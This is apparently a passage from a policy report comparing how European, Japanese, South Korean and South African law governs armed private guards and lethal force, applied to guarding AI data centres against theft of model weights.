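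The government's regional representatives normally decide which other sites qualify. Each guard also needs a firearms licence from the Guardia Civil, Spain's military-style police force, and must practise shooting regularly. The usual weapon is a .38 revolver, with a shotgun for some posts. Guards may carry their weapons only on duty.

Italy has a much older system. A 1931 public security code lets property owners employ sworn private guards, and companies licensed by the prefect can provide them to customers. The prefect also approves each guard. A guard needs a separate licence to carry a pistol, but the authorities grant these routinely.

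A 2008 change to the code's regulations reserves the guarding of energy and telecommunications infrastructure, high-technology products and other potentially sensitive targets for sworn guards, unless the police do the job. An AI data centre seems to fit this description. If so, an operator near Milan would have to use sworn guards unless the police guarded the site. The rule does not require every sworn guard to carry a gun, but sworn guards usually can.

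Poland's 1997 Act on the Protection of Persons and Property requires certain sites to have either a specialist armed protection unit or adequate technical security. These sites include telecommunications facilities, factories with unique products and places on the official list of critical infrastructure. The provincial governor, or voivode, lists the sites that have this duty. The unit can belong to the site's operator or to a licensed company, and the police authorise its weapons. If the voivode listed an AI data centre, its operator could probably have an armed unit, but it might also be able to satisfy the law with alarms, cameras and strong doors.

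Bulgaria replaced its law on private security in 2018. The police license the companies, and guards can work with firearms if they also meet the requirements of the weapons law. Hiring armed guards for a data centre would probably be easier there than in any of the northern states, though the site itself may need approval.

In the table, "basic training" means the compulsory course for ordinary guards. The training figures come from Button and Stiernstedt and are about ten years old.

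| State | Who decides | Weapons and places | Training | Would an AI data centre qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Nobody arms guards on land | None on land | Compulsory diploma | No |
| Denmark | Nobody arms guards on land | None on land | 100–120 hours of basic training | No |
| Ireland | Police, in theory | Almost no new handgun certificates | 20–39 hours of basic training | Very unlikely |
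| France | Prefect, for each site and period | Categories A1 and B, at the approved site | Specific training for armed work | Only with an exceptional risk to life |
| Germany | Local weapons authority | Mainly handguns, during a specific assignment | Test on weapons and the law | Possibly, if the site is in danger and needs guns |
| Belgium | Interior minister | Firearms for the approved work | 127 hours of basic training, plus firearms training | Uncertain |
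| Spain | Government's regional representative; Guardia Civil for the gun licence | Revolver or shotgun, on duty | 180 hours of basic training, plus regular shooting | Plausibly, given the value of the chips |
| Italy | Prefect | Usually a pistol, at the assigned property | Shooting course | Probably |
| Poland | Interior minister for the company; police for the weapons | Weapons held by the employer, at the protected site | 245 hours of basic training | Yes, if the voivode lists it |
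| Bulgaria | Police | Mainly handguns | 40–59 hours of basic training | Probably |

### Sweden's protected sites

Sweden fits none of these groups because it gives some private guards police-like powers whether or not they carry guns. Under the Protection Act of 2010, the authorities can declare a building or area a protected site to guard it against sabotage, espionage and terrorism. Entering without permission is then a crime. Police officers, soldiers or *skyddsvakter* (protective guards) can guard the site, and many *skyddsvakter* work for private companies.

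These guards may ask people to identify themselves, search them and their vehicles, turn them away and, if that isn't enough, detain them temporarily. At or near the site, they have the same power as a police officer to arrest someone suspected of crimes such as espionage or sabotage. They need separate permission to carry a firearm.

For an AI company worried about stolen model weights, the power to search may be more useful than a pistol, since an engineer leaving with a drive in his bag is unlikely to open fire. But the company can appoint protective guards only after the authorities designate the site, on statutory grounds that include electronic communications, energy and the defence industry. A data centre that the Swedish government relies on in a crisis would have a good case for designation, but the case would be weaker for one that trains a commercial model for a foreign company,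 unless the government came to see the model itself as important to national defence.

### How many guards are armed?

Nobody seems to have a good recent figure for the share of private guards who are armed. The Small Arms Survey took its numbers from a 2008 CoESS survey, which counted guards authorised to be armed. They made up about 40 percent of guards in Bulgaria, just under 25 percent in Spain and Slovenia, and less than 10 percent in Germany and Sweden. These figures probably overstated how many guards had a gun at any given moment, because many authorised guards shared weapons from an armoury with colleagues on other shifts.

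Most countries in that survey allowed guards to use only handguns. A few allowed shotguns, and almost all banned automatic weapons. If this is still broadly true, a company whose plan for stopping attackers depends on rifles will have far fewer countries to choose from.

Newer figures from CoESS don't show what share of guards are armed. Cools and Pashley report that about 82 percent of the 34 European countries they covered allowed guards to use weapons. "Weapons" may include more than guns, and for several countries, including Bulgaria, Denmark and Italy, they had to rely on older reports. CoESS's *Key Figures* now puts the industry at two million guards and 45,000 companies.

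### Do stricter states have more armed guards?

Button and Stiernstedt gave 26 member states scores out of 100 for matters such as licensing, training and penalties. Their comparison gives little support to the idea that states regulate guards more strictly if they let them carry guns, or that strict states tend to refuse to arm them. Belgium came top with 94, followed by Spain, for which the paper gives both 88 and 92 (Spain's component scores add up to 92).

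The four states where armed guards are well established average 64, about the same as the 65 for the three that arm almost nobody. In the first group, Spain is near the top, but Poland scores 60, Bulgaria 56 and Italy only 46. In the second, Ireland scores 74, the Netherlands 62 and Denmark 58. France, Germany and Belgium average 75, mostly because of Belgium's score. Ten countries are too few to prove much, and the scores predate the new French, Belgian and Bulgarian laws.

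The score was also not designed to show which states allow armed guards. Only two points depend on firearms, and a state gets them for having a rule, whether the rule allows guns or bans them. Even so, Denmark gets both points and the Netherlands gets none, though the Small Arms Survey lists both countries as banning guns. The training figures are also inconsistent, since Poland is listed at 245 hours but also named among countries that require little or no training.

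The ranking by Cools and Pashley supports the same conclusion. It puts Spain in the strictest group and Poland in the most lenient, although guards can be armed in both. It also rates Italy as strict, while Button and Stiernstedt place Italy near the bottom of theirs. An AI company choosing between Milan and Madrid would learn more by asking the local prefect or government representative what evidence they would want to see than from either ranking.

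## When does European human rights law allow a guard to kill?

In practice, European human rights law allows a fatal shooting only when the person shot was a danger to other people, or when the shooter had good reason to think so. Protecting property is not an accepted purpose, however much the property is worth. This is settled for police officers and soldiers, but less certain for private guards, because the law binds states and not companies, and lawyers disagree about how much violence a state may let private people use.

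The rule is in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Turkey and every EU state. People who think a state has broken Article 2 can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, usually after trying the national courts. A state cannot suspend the article in peacetime, even after a terrorist attack.

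### Three purposes and a strict test

Article 2 protects everyone's right to life but accepts that force sometimes causes death. The force must be "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes:

- defending any person from unlawful violence;
- making a lawful arrest, or preventing the escape of someone lawfully detained;
- lawful action to put down a riot or insurrection.

A police officer therefore can't justify shooting an arsonist by citing the building's value, but he may be able to if people were inside.

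The test of absolute necessity is stricter than the one the European Court of Human Rights uses for limits on privacy or free speech. The force must be strictly proportionate to its purpose, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's staff prepared and which does not bind the judges. The test covers all lethal force and can apply even if the victim survives.

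The three purposes are exceptions to a ban and do not give anyone new powers. A guard who shoots to make an arrest still needs a power of arrest under national law.

### What the leading cases require

In *McCann* (1995), the Court examined how the authorities had planned an operation as well as how the soldiers carried it out. British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar in March 1988. Their superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers fired when they thought the suspects were reaching for a detonator. The suspects were unarmed and had no detonator on them, and the car contained no bomb, although they had been planning an attack and had explosives in Spain.

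The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. It found fault with the people in charge, who could have stopped the suspects at the border but let them in, and who had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts. *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995) reported that the authorities had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence, which was especially dangerous because the soldiers were trained to shoot to kill. The Court ruled against Britain by ten votes to nine. The dissenters in *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues, 1995) warned against judging the planners with hindsight.

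Planners at a data centre could make a similar mistake. Suppose a company tells the local gendarmes that anyone who gets through its fence is probably a foreign commando, and their commander repeats this without checking. A gendarme who then shoots a lost delivery driver may have acted in good faith, but the state could still lose the case.

*Nachova* (2005) is more directly relevant to theft. Military police went to arrest two Bulgarian conscripts who had run away from a military construction crew. ERRC's *Nachova and Others v Bulgaria* (2005), an account by a Roma rights organisation, records that the men were known to be unarmed and not dangerous. The police killed them with automatic fire, in daylight, in the neighbourhood where one man's grandmother lived. Bulgarian rules let military police shoot any fugitive serviceman who did not surrender after a shouted warning and a warning shot.

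In *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that officers may not use potentially lethal force to arrest someone if they know that he threatens nobody's life or limb and do not suspect him of a violent offence, even if he will otherwise escape. The Court also criticised the planning of the operation. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, a heavily armed team set out with orders to use all available means, without first discussing what threat the two men they were sent to arrest posed.

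Fleeing suspects do not always win such cases. In *Ghaoui v. France* (2025), the Court accepted a police officer's shot at a car whose driver was trying to evade questioning, although the shot left the driver paraplegic. But a man running away on foot usually doesn't pose the lethal danger that a moving car does.

*Makaratzis* (2004) concerned the rules a state gives its police. A driver ran a red light in central Athens and broke through five roadblocks. Officers fired at his car during the chase and again after he had stopped at a petrol station, and he survived with several injuries. According to the High Court of Justice's *Collins, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2016), an English ruling on self-defence, Greek law gave police little guidance on when they could use guns, requiring only that shooting be absolutely necessary and that they had exhausted less extreme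 methods. The European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had failed to protect the driver's life by law. It did not decide whether the shooting itself had been absolutely necessary.

To satisfy Article 2, a government that arms its officers must therefore give them usable rules, not just a statute that repeats the words "absolutely necessary". It must also investigate properly, which Greece had not done. Statewatch's *Greece* reports that some officers left the scene without identifying themselves or handing in their weapons, and that the police never found most of the bullets. A Greek court acquitted the officers.

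### How Article 2 reaches a private guard

Only states have signed the Convention, so if a private guard kills an intruder, the intruder's family can bring a case at the European Court of Human Rights only against the state, not against the guard or his employer.

The family might argue, for example, that the state's criminal law did not protect him. Article 2 requires states to have effective criminal laws against violence, and police and courts to enforce them. The family might also argue that the guard should never have had a gun. In a Finnish case about a school shooting, the Court stressed that states must adopt safeguards against the misuse of firearms and apply them rigorously. The police had not taken a student's gun away after his internet posts cast doubt on whether he was fit to have one. A government that licensed armed guards and ignored later warnings about one of them could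 face the same complaint. Or the family might argue that the police accepted the company's account of the shooting without looking for other evidence.

For the guard himself, the limit arrives through national criminal law, which may be stricter than the Convention.

To see the difference between a police officer and a private guard, suppose each shoots and kills an unarmed thief who is running away with a box of chips.

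| | Police officer | Private guard |
|---|---|---|
| What the state answers for in Strasbourg | The shooting itself, as well as its laws and investigation | Its laws, gun controls and investigation |
| Main test | Was the force absolutely necessary? | Did the state have effective laws and enforce them? |
| Orders and training | The Court examines both | Relevant mainly to how the state licensed the guard |
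| If a national court convicts the shooter | The state is still responsible for the death | The state has probably done its duty |
| If national law allows the shooting | The state is in breach under *Nachova* | Lawyers disagree |

Some private guards are hard to place in this table. Under Sweden's rules on protected sites, a guard from a private company can have police-like powers from the state. The High Court of Justice cites a Strasbourg ruling that distinguishes purely private violence from killings by private parties with a state's collusion. Strasbourg might well treat a guard using state powers under state direction as an agent of the state, and judge his shot by the same test as a police officer's.

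### How much violence may national law allow?

In England, this dispute concerns householders and honest mistakes. In December 2013, Denby Collins entered a family's home through an unlocked door at about three in the morning. The householder held him in a headlock for roughly six minutes until the police came, and Collins went into a coma from which doctors did not expect him to recover. Prosecutors decided not to charge the householder.

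Under the English rule for householders, force is automatically unreasonable if it was "grossly disproportionate". For everyone else, including guards at work, any disproportionate force is unreasonable. Collins's family argued that the householder rule was incompatible with Article 2 because it allowed disproportionate violence against intruders.

The High Court of Justice disagreed. It said prosecutors had misread the rule, because a householder's force must be reasonable even if it is not grossly disproportionate. It also held that Article 2 requires a state to have laws that reasonably deter violence, and that the test of absolute necessity does not apply to those laws. In any case, it added, the European Court of Human Rights had accepted the English standard of reasonable force even when police officers used it.

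The court's reasoning about Article 2 still matters to a guard because it covers private violence in general. But the judges also thought that what is reasonable for a bouncer, whose job involves restraining people, may differ from what is reasonable for a householder without that experience. A court would probably expect more of a trained guard too.

In *Householders, Self-Defence and the Right to Life*, Collins and Ashworth (2016) criticised the judges for not starting from the fact that the intruder also had a right to life. (The first author shares the claimant's surname.) They wanted the court to examine proportionality more closely, because they feared it would be overlooked in a general question about what was reasonable. They also denied that Strasbourg had been consistent about mistaken beliefs. *McCann* required good reasons for such a belief, but in some later cases the Court seemed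 to ask only whether the belief was honest.

This could decide whether a guard who shoots the wrong person is convicted. Suppose a guard shoots an engineer leaving a data hall at midnight because he mistakes the black drive in her hand for a pistol. Even if a jury found his belief honest but unreasonable, English criminal law would judge him on the facts as he believed them to be. Leverick (2002), in *Is English self-defence law incompatible with Article 2 of the ECHR?*, concluded long before *Collins* that this rule breaches Article 2. She also argued that the Strasbourg court missed a chance to say so in an earlier case, *Caraher*, because it misunderstood English law.

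The best defence of the English rule is that a murder conviction should depend on what the person actually believed, since people who think they are about to die don't have long to check. Leverick's position protects the engineer, who did nothing wrong and could not have known what the guard would imagine.

The Strasbourg court has since narrowed the gap with its March 2016 ruling in *Armani Da Silva*. The case concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005 because they mistook him for a suicide bomber. The Court said the main question was whether an officer honestly and genuinely believed that force was necessary. If he had no good reasons from his own point of view, the Court would probably doubt that he believed it. The Court found the English test close enough to its own, which weakens Leverick's argument. *The Police Are Innocent as Long as* (2018), a note in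 the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, criticises the result and calls the English requirements for self-defence oddly lenient compared with those for other defences to homicide.

The engineer's family could win damages from the guard's employer even if a jury acquitted the guard. In a civil claim against a chief constable, reported in the New Law Journal, the Court of Appeal held that a mistaken belief in an attack is a defence only if it is reasonable. The House of Lords later agreed.

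Section 32 of the German Criminal Code allows necessary force against an unlawful attack, including an attack on property. According to Esser, a German law professor, the prevailing academic view in Germany, which he shares, is that a private person may in some circumstances kill an attacker to protect material goods, unless the harm is massively out of proportion to what is at stake. Killing a boy who steals apples would clearly be disproportionate in this way, but it is less clear that killing a man who carries off an AI model worth hundreds of millions of euros would be.

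Supporters of this view read the three purposes in Article 2 as limits on the state that don't apply between private people. They accept that the state must protect life, but argue that an attacker doesn't need its protection. Their reasoning is presumably that he can save himself by giving up, while the owner can end the attack only by resisting.

Their opponents, whose view Esser says is more common internationally, argue that a state fails in its duty to protect life if it permits intentional killing to protect property. They do not object to lethal self-defence against an attack on a person. Their argument seems stronger, because it would be strange if a private guard could shoot an unarmed thief when a police officer, with his training and public accountability, could not. However, the High Court observed in 2016 that the Strasbourg court had not yet said in detail what Article 2 requires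 of a state's criminal law on private violence, so the German view is not plainly wrong.

Even a guard who relied on it would have to use the mildest means that would work. If there is time, German courts normally expect a person with a gun to threaten to use it before firing, and to aim somewhere less dangerous before shooting to kill. France's Penal Code, by contrast, rules out such killings.

### An unarmed intruder with model weights

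Suppose an unarmed man breaks into a data centre at night and copies a model's weights onto a device small enough to carry in one hand. He is walking towards the gate, where a guard lawfully carries a pistol, and he ignores an order to stop. To make the test as strict as possible, suppose the guard is a police officer.

Defence from unlawful violence does not appear to justify shooting the man, because he is stealing something and endangers nobody at the gate.

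The officer can lawfully arrest the man, but *Nachova* rules out shooting him to do it, since he threatens nobody and burglary of an empty building is not a violent offence. The same applies if he has escaped from the officer's custody, because the men in *Nachova* were also fugitives. His presence in a forbidden area would not justify shooting him either. The European Court of Human Rights found it unjustified when Turkish soldiers shot dead an unarmed Greek Cypriot who had entered the buffer zone in Cyprus.

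One man with a storage device is not a riot or an insurrection.

The officer may still shut the gate, tackle the man and take the device. If a pistol is his only means of stopping a thief, the state may also be in breach of human rights law. In a Turkish case, security forces used machine guns against a violent demonstration because they had no batons, shields, tear gas or rubber bullets, and the Court ruled against Turkey. A state that posts officers at a data centre should expect thefts and give the officers non-lethal equipment to stop them.

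### Could stolen weights endanger lives?

The company could also argue that stopping the man would protect other people. A capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack on a hospital or build a weapon, and nobody can get the weights back once the man has sent them to his employer. Article 2 permits force in defence of "any person", and it does not expressly require the violence to come from the man at the gate or to happen that night. The company could add that the Court accepted the soldiers' reasons for shooting the suspects in *McCann*, even though the suspects were unarmed.

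This argument is serious, but it almost certainly fails on these facts. The soldiers in *McCann* thought that people would die within seconds if a suspect pressed a button, and that shooting was the only way to prevent it. Before anyone dies because of stolen weights, someone has to receive the model, get it running on suitable hardware, decide to use it for an attack and succeed where he would have failed without it. This could take months, and in that time the authorities might find the buyer, warn the likely targets or repair the software that the attackers meant to exploit. The thief may also be working for a competitor who wants to sell a cheaper chatbot and has no plans for an attack.

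The Court has not specified, in hours or percentages, how imminent or how likely the violence must be, and none of the leading cases concerns stolen data. It does not require certainty, since it accepts honest mistakes made for good reasons. But the officer would need good reasons to believe that particular violence was coming and that only an immediate, potentially lethal shot could stop it. A general belief that powerful models are dangerous would not be enough.

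The law on when police must protect people supports this. Police must step in to protect an identified person from a criminal when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate" risk to that person's life. This test determines when a state must act, not when an officer may kill, and the Court applies it less strictly than the test of absolute necessity. It would therefore be odd if a danger too vague and distant to oblige the police to act could justify a killing.

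Now suppose reliable intelligence shows that the man's accomplices need only this model to launch a cyberattack on a city's hospitals within the hour, and that he will transmit the weights as soon as he gets outside. If the officer has tried everything else, the case begins to look like *McCann*, though a court might still doubt whether a cyberattack counts as violence before it has hurt anyone. The planners would have to justify the lack of a stronger gate and show that the intelligence was as good as they had told the officer it was. The test of absolute necessity applies even to large counter-terrorist operations, although the Court allows for the difficulty of a crisis.

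A private guard would be in a weaker position in most countries. He would have to show that this chain of events justified self-defence under ordinary law, which often requires an attack that is happening or about to happen, and he is unlikely to have seen any of the intelligence. In Germany he might have a better defence if he relied on the theft, which the law treats as continuing while the thief escapes with the stolen goods.

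### The same intruder with a gun

If the man points a pistol at the guard or at a cleaner near the gate, a police officer or a private guard may shoot him if nothing less will stop him. This is defence from unlawful violence, so the weights are irrelevant. A guard who has good reason to mistake a replica for a real pistol is also likely to be legally protected.

The case is harder if the man has a pistol in his belt. Carrying it is not yet an attack, so the guard should take cover and order him to put it down if there is time. The guard may shoot first, but only if he has reason to think the man is about to fire, such as seeing his hand move to the grip. If the man throws the pistol away and keeps walking with the device, the guard no longer has a reason to shoot him, even though the man still has the weights.

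## How does Japan protect critical sites with unarmed guards?

Private guards on land in Japan can't carry firearms. They watch the fence, check badges and call the police, who deal with anyone armed. Police with rifles and submachine guns are stationed at nuclear plants, but no Japanese law seems to require the same for data centres. South Korea, by contrast, arms private guards at sites it considers vital.

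### A citizen's powers

Under the Security Services Act of 1972, a company that guards property for customers needs certification from a public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees the police in each prefecture. Under Article 15, certification gives guards no special powers. According to the National Police Agency (警察庁) circular *警備業法等の解釈運用基準について（通達）* (2024), guarding resembles police work but serves one paying customer, so guards may act only within that customer's private right to control the premises. A foreign security company needs certification even for a short job in Japan.

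As in Britain, the Act covers only guarding for others, so an AI company can use its own staff to guard its own building without certification. Under the circular, a landlord who contracts with tenants to guard a shared building against theft is in the security business, but ordinary care of his own building doesn't count. The position on shared buildings is unclear in Britain.

Japanese labour law bars security companies from lending guards to a customer who then directs them. The security company must train and supervise them itself. An AI company that wants guards who take its orders, as RAND's third security level might suggest, would therefore do better to employ them directly.

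Vetting is a weak point. The police check the criminal records of people who apply to run a security company, but the company has to screen its own guards using the methods available to any private employer. The National Police Agency suggests a signed declaration, a CV, an interview and, if the applicant agrees, a call to a previous employer. A spy with a good cover story could pass all of these checks.

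### Batons, but no guns

The Firearms and Swords Control Act of 1958 bans the possession of guns, except by police officers, soldiers and others whose official duties require them. Private individuals can get permits for purposes such as hunting, pest control and target shooting, but not for guarding. Illegal possession of a handgun carries one to ten years in prison. Like Britain and the Netherlands, Japan makes an exception at sea: a law of November 2013 lets private armed guards work on Japanese-flagged oil tankers in pirate-infested waters (Williams 2014).

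Article 17 of the Security Services Act lets each prefecture restrict what else guards carry. In Fukushima, 福島県公安委員会's *警備業者及び警備員が携帯する護身用具の制限等に関する規則* (1972), the public safety commission's rule on protective equipment, allows:

- batons up to 90 centimetres long and 460 grams in weight;
- staffs up to 130 centimetres long and 690 grams in weight;
- shields that are not made of metal;
- the *sasumata*, a pole with a U-shaped fork for pinning someone against a wall;
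- other items that neither alarm people much nor risk serious injury.

The rule lets guards carry staffs only on certain jobs. Guards who respond to remote alarms may carry one, but guards posted at a building may do so only if police officers are already guarding it and it is on a list that includes airports, nuclear plants, embassies and waterworks. Data centres are not on the list, though a clause on similar facilities might cover one if a terrorist attack on it could seriously harm many people or their property. The police would still have to be there first. At an ordinary data centre in Fukushima, a guard responding to a remote alarm may therefore carry a longer stick than a guard posted at the gate.

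### What can a guard do about an intruder?

Entering a guarded building or its enclosed grounds without good reason is a crime under Article 130 of the Japanese Penal Code, unlike simple trespass in England. A guard who catches a man climbing the fence of a data centre can arrest him immediately, because Article 213 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets anyone arrest a person caught in the act. The law also counts someone as caught in the act if they are found shortly afterwards with stolen goods or running away from pursuers.

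The guard may use as much force as the arrest reasonably requires. In 1975, the Supreme Court acquitted a man who had struck the helmsman of an abalone poachers' boat with a bamboo pole while trying to arrest him.

A guard who arrests someone must hand him over to the police or a prosecutor immediately. The National Police Agency gives the example of guards who hold a thief for a long time while they search his belongings and question him about his identity, which breaches Article 15. An AI company would want its guards to do this if it suspected that the man had a drive full of model weights, but they should hold him and leave the search to the police. The company has more freedom with its own employees and visitors, since it can make a bag search a condition of entry.

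Copying model weights is not theft under the Japanese Penal Code, which treats theft as the taking of physical property. It may be a crime under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects trade secrets. A guard who caught someone doing it could arrest them, though few guards would recognise the crime by watching an engineer use a computer.

Article 36 of the Penal Code allows a person to defend his own or someone else's rights, including property rights, against an imminent unlawful attack if he has no reasonable alternative. The force he uses must also be reasonable. If a guard uses excessive force, the court may reduce or waive his punishment. A 1930 law extends self-defence to killing or injuring an intruder in a guarded building, but only to remove a present danger to someone's life, body or chastity. The Supreme Court has held that even then the force must be reasonable. A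 guard could use his baton on a burglar who attacks him with a knife, but he could not claim self-defence if he beat a man to death just to stop him stealing a box of computer chips.

Neither law helps guards much against an intruder with a gun, because they have no guns themselves. Their best option is to get people behind a locked door and call the police.

### Police with rifles at nuclear plants

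Japan's reactor law requires nuclear plant operators to provide fences, sensors, strong doors and identity checks. Private guards patrol and search people's belongings. A resident police unit provides armed protection, and Coast Guard ships watch the sea. *原子力施設のテロ対策*, an overview by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (原子力規制委員会), notes that the reactor law does not require the police or Coast Guard presence. The government can therefore strengthen or withdraw that presence without amending the law, and the law does not entitle operators to police protection.

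The police began guarding nuclear sites around the clock after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *警察における原子力関連施設に対する防護* (池内 2007), a slide presentation by a National Police Agency official, describes the terrorist threat since those attacks as extremely severe. The slides list submachine guns, rifles and special vehicles for the riot police's firearms units.

青木, 福本 and colleagues (2002) reported in *不審者侵入訓練実施報告書* that, during a 2002 exercise at the Tokai nuclear site, an attack using a vehicle unfolded far faster than they had expected and some guards showed no fighting spirit. They concluded that once an attack began, the operator would be almost powerless until the authorities arrived. A data centre operator with unarmed guards would be in much the same position.

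The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami cut off power and cooling, raised the concern that terrorists could try to do the same on purpose. The National Police Agency's (警察庁) *テロ等の未然防止のための原子力関連施設の警戒警備の強化*, a briefing from after the accident, also mentions North Korean agents and possible reprisals for the death of Osama bin Laden. It describes permanently stationed units with rifles, machine pistols and vehicles that can withstand bullets and explosions. The agency's *原子力関係経費 平成24年度概算要求ヒアリング* (2011), a budget request from that November, asked for another 307 million yen so that these units could deal with bombs. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for the number of officers at each plant.

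Japan has more specialised counter-terrorist police than the resident units. An order from the Kochi prefectural police (高知県警察), *機動隊への専門部隊の設置について（通達乙）* (2024), gives the prefecture's firearms unit the job of blocking and arresting armed offenders and stopping them from killing anyone. If the police send in their special assault unit, the firearms unit supports it. Kochi has no nuclear plant, but a resident unit elsewhere would presumably have a similar role and try to contain attackers until specialists arrived.

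Japanese law also limits when police may shoot. Article 7 of the Police Duties Execution Act lets an officer use a weapon to injure someone mainly in self-defence or necessity, or to arrest a person who is suspected of a serious violent crime and resists or flees. It would not normally allow an officer to shoot an unarmed thief.

### Should soldiers take over?

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2022 revived a debate about whether police are enough to protect Japan's. That March, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told parliament that the government would consider whether other prefectures could copy Fukui, which has a dedicated police unit for its nuclear plants (時事通信 [Jiji Press], *「原発に専従警備隊」を議論 岸田首相、国連改革の必要性強調*, 2022). Others wanted the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to defend the plants.

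By law, soldiers are a backup to the police, and the prime minister can order them to restore public security if the police can't cope. Since 2001, the prime minister has also been able to send them to guard Japanese and American military bases against terrorism before that point, but parliament did not extend this power to nuclear plants.

Riot police have neither the weapons nor the training to deal with missiles or large commando raids, so supporters of a military role have a good point about those threats. But a missile battery can protect a plant without infantry at its gate. Against a few armed saboteurs, resident police have an advantage because they already have the power to arrest people. The weakest part of the present arrangement may be the handover to the military. The police would first have to recognise that they were losing, and the prime minister would then have to issue an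 order, while the attackers were inside the fence.

### Would the police guard a data centre?

Japanese police would probably post armed officers at an AI site only after a specific threat. They could do so without a new law because they already have a general duty to protect life and property. A company could ask for armed officers but would have no right to insist. Japan also seems to have no equivalent of the British power that lets a company pay for armed nuclear police.

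The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 aims to secure what the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan (2022) translates as "Specified Social Infrastructure Services", but it does not station police at the sites. Under the Act, the government screens important equipment and outsourced maintenance at designated companies to prevent a hostile state from using them for sabotage. The Act covers sectors such as electricity, telecommunications and finance. Data centres were not a separate sector when the screening began in 2024, though a bank's data centre could come under scrutiny as its supplier.

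島根県's *テロの未然防止と災害等への対処*, a list of police priorities in Shimane prefecture, includes guarding nuclear plants and other important facilities. It treats economic security separately, mainly as a matter of preventing technology leaks. Police in such a prefecture would therefore be more likely to advise a foreign AI company on espionage than to send a squad with rifles to guard it.

### South Korea's armed private guards

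Japan once let people who wanted a police constable pay for one. South Korea copied the idea in 1962 to protect important facilities that its poor government couldn't afford to guard. *韓国における警備業の現状* (2012), a study by the Japanese foundation 社会安全研究財団, explains that South Korea's "petition police" are civilians, paid by the facility, who can question people and use weapons there much as police officers do. They are personally liable for any damage they cause.

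In April 2001, South Korea created a second group, the "special guards", who work for private security companies at designated national facilities. *민간경비원의 권한에 대한 연구* (최, 2009) explains that most ordinary guards, by contrast, have only a citizen's rights of self-defence, necessity and arrest.

In South Korea, the state owns the special guards' guns, although the facility pays for them. Under Article 14 of the Security Services Industry Act, the facility's owner asks for weapons, which can include pistols and rifles. The regional police chief buys them, the owner reimburses the cost and transfers them to the state, and the local police then lend them back. The owner and the police are both responsible for looking after the guns. Guards may not take them out of their assigned area without good reason.

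The guards answer to several people. They have to obey the local police chief and the facility's owner as well as their own superiors, and they may not strike. The statute itself limits when they can shoot. A guard may use a weapon only if nothing else will protect the facility, and may normally harm someone only in one of two situations:

- an intruder with a weapon or explosives keeps resisting after at least three demands to surrender, and the guard has good reason to think nothing else will stop him;
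- an armed spy has entered the facility and refuses to surrender.

The second situation reflects the threat from North Korea. An intruder who starts shooting immediately could kill a guard who follows the three-warning requirement literally, but the guard would still have the ordinary right to defend himself.

Training has been a persistent problem for South Korea's special guards. 최, 유 and 이 (2008), in *특수경비원 교육훈련의 개선방안에 대한 연구*, criticized the choice of subjects and textbooks. *특수경비원 무기사용 훈련체계의 발전방향* (2016) found that the rules still didn't specify how to teach or test shooting, that later practice was optional, and that training schools had trouble getting guns legally. 경찰청's *경비업법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2021), a draft rule from the Korean police, would require companies to submit documents on guards' mental fitness before deploying them. An AI company should ask how often its guards have fired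 their weapons.

A data centre could qualify for special guards if the defence minister designated it as a national facility. Under the United Defence Act, the minister consults the relevant ministries and the intelligence service, and considers whether the site's capture, destruction or paralysis would seriously affect national security or people's lives. A 2022 fire at a data centre in Pangyo disrupted KakaoTalk, the messaging service most Koreans use, so an operator that provides essential services would have a serious case for designation. The case would be harder to make for a site that only trains models for a foreign company, since few Koreans would notice if it went offline.

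### Choosing between the two countries

South Korea is the better choice for a company that wants armed guards, but only if it can get the designation. The company should find out whether it can before signing a lease or starting to build. Designation would also make the owner responsible for a defence plan and put the site under closer government supervision. A company worried about the host state reading its models might see that supervision as a drawback.

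In Japan, the company would have to design the building assuming that nobody inside has a gun, with doors and walls that delay attackers for longer than the police take to arrive. It shouldn't rely on an alarm company's guards to get there in time. The National Police Agency accepts "about 20 minutes" or "within 25 minutes" as contract wording for how long these guards normally take to reach a site. That is much too slow for the five-minute response in the SL5 draft, and the guards would be unarmed.

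The difference matters most for armed sabotage, because Korea's special guards could return fire before the police arrived. But criminals in Japan rarely have guns. Strict gun laws don't rule out an armed attack, though, as the killing of former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun showed in 2022.

A tenant has another difficulty in South Korea, because the facility's owner applies for the weapons. If an American company rents one hall in a shared building near Seoul, its landlord would have to want armed guards too, and the other tenants might object.

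## What happens where private guards are heavily armed?

In South Africa and much of Latin America, private guards can legally carry guns at ordinary commercial sites, which an AI company can't arrange in Britain or Japan. But South African security companies lose well over a hundred guns a month, some of the companies belong to people with alleged links to organised crime, and the regulator admits that it can't track the guns. Violence also leads people to hire armed guards, so these problems don't prove that arming guards makes a country violent.

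### How a South African company arms a guard

By 31 March 2025, South Africa had about 637,675 active security officers and 17,146 active security companies, according to The Citizen's *Private security 'opens door to crime'*. The police had just over 180,000 employees, including civilians.

The Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority (PSIRA) registers companies and guards under a 2001 Act and enforces a code of conduct. Unlike in Britain, guards employed directly by a site's owner must register too. Guards normally have to be South African citizens or permanent residents, so a foreign AI company usually couldn't bring in its own guards from abroad.

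PSIRA has no say over gun licences, which only the police can issue or revoke (Dolley, 2025, *Alarm and applause after Police Minister Mchunu takes aim at private security*). Under the Firearms Control Act 2000, a security company applies to the police for licences in its own name and appoints someone responsible for its guns. It may only give a gun to a guard with a competency certificate, which requires training and a background check. The company must record who has each gun and lock away any not in use. The Act bans fully automatic weapons but lets companies license semi-automatic rifles.

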